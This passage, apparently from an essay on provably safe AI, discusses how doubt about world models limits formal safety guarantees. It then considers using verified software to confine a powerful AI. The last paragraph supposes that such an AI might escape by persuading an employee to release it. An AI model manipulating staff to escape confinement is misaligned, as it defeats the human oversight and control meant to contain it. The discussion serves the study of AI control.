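If e is one in a million and m is one in ten, the guarantee for the real world is only that the chance of harm is at most about 10%. Improving the proof would hardly change this figure, because almost all of it comes from doubt about the model.

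Dalrymple and colleagues require a model of the world to cover all the relevant effects, but not to be complete. This requirement is similar to adequacy for purpose, and it makes the approach more practical. But it's still hard to know which effects will be relevant when an AI is new, so premises 2 and 3 apply to a proof about social effects much as they apply to a test in a simulated society.

Ammann hopes the programme's tools will eventually help with models of epidemics and national economies. Ammann says researchers may need to check whether such models are consistent rather than correct. That could usefully expose contradictions and hidden assumptions, but a consistent model of employers can still be wrong.

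Proof might help confine a powerful AI even if nobody can prove anything about its aims. Engineers could use a world model that contains only a computer to prove that the confining software has no memory errors. This would close one way out for the AI, whatever its aims. The AI might still persuade an employee to let it out, and the engineers would need a model of the employee to rule that out.
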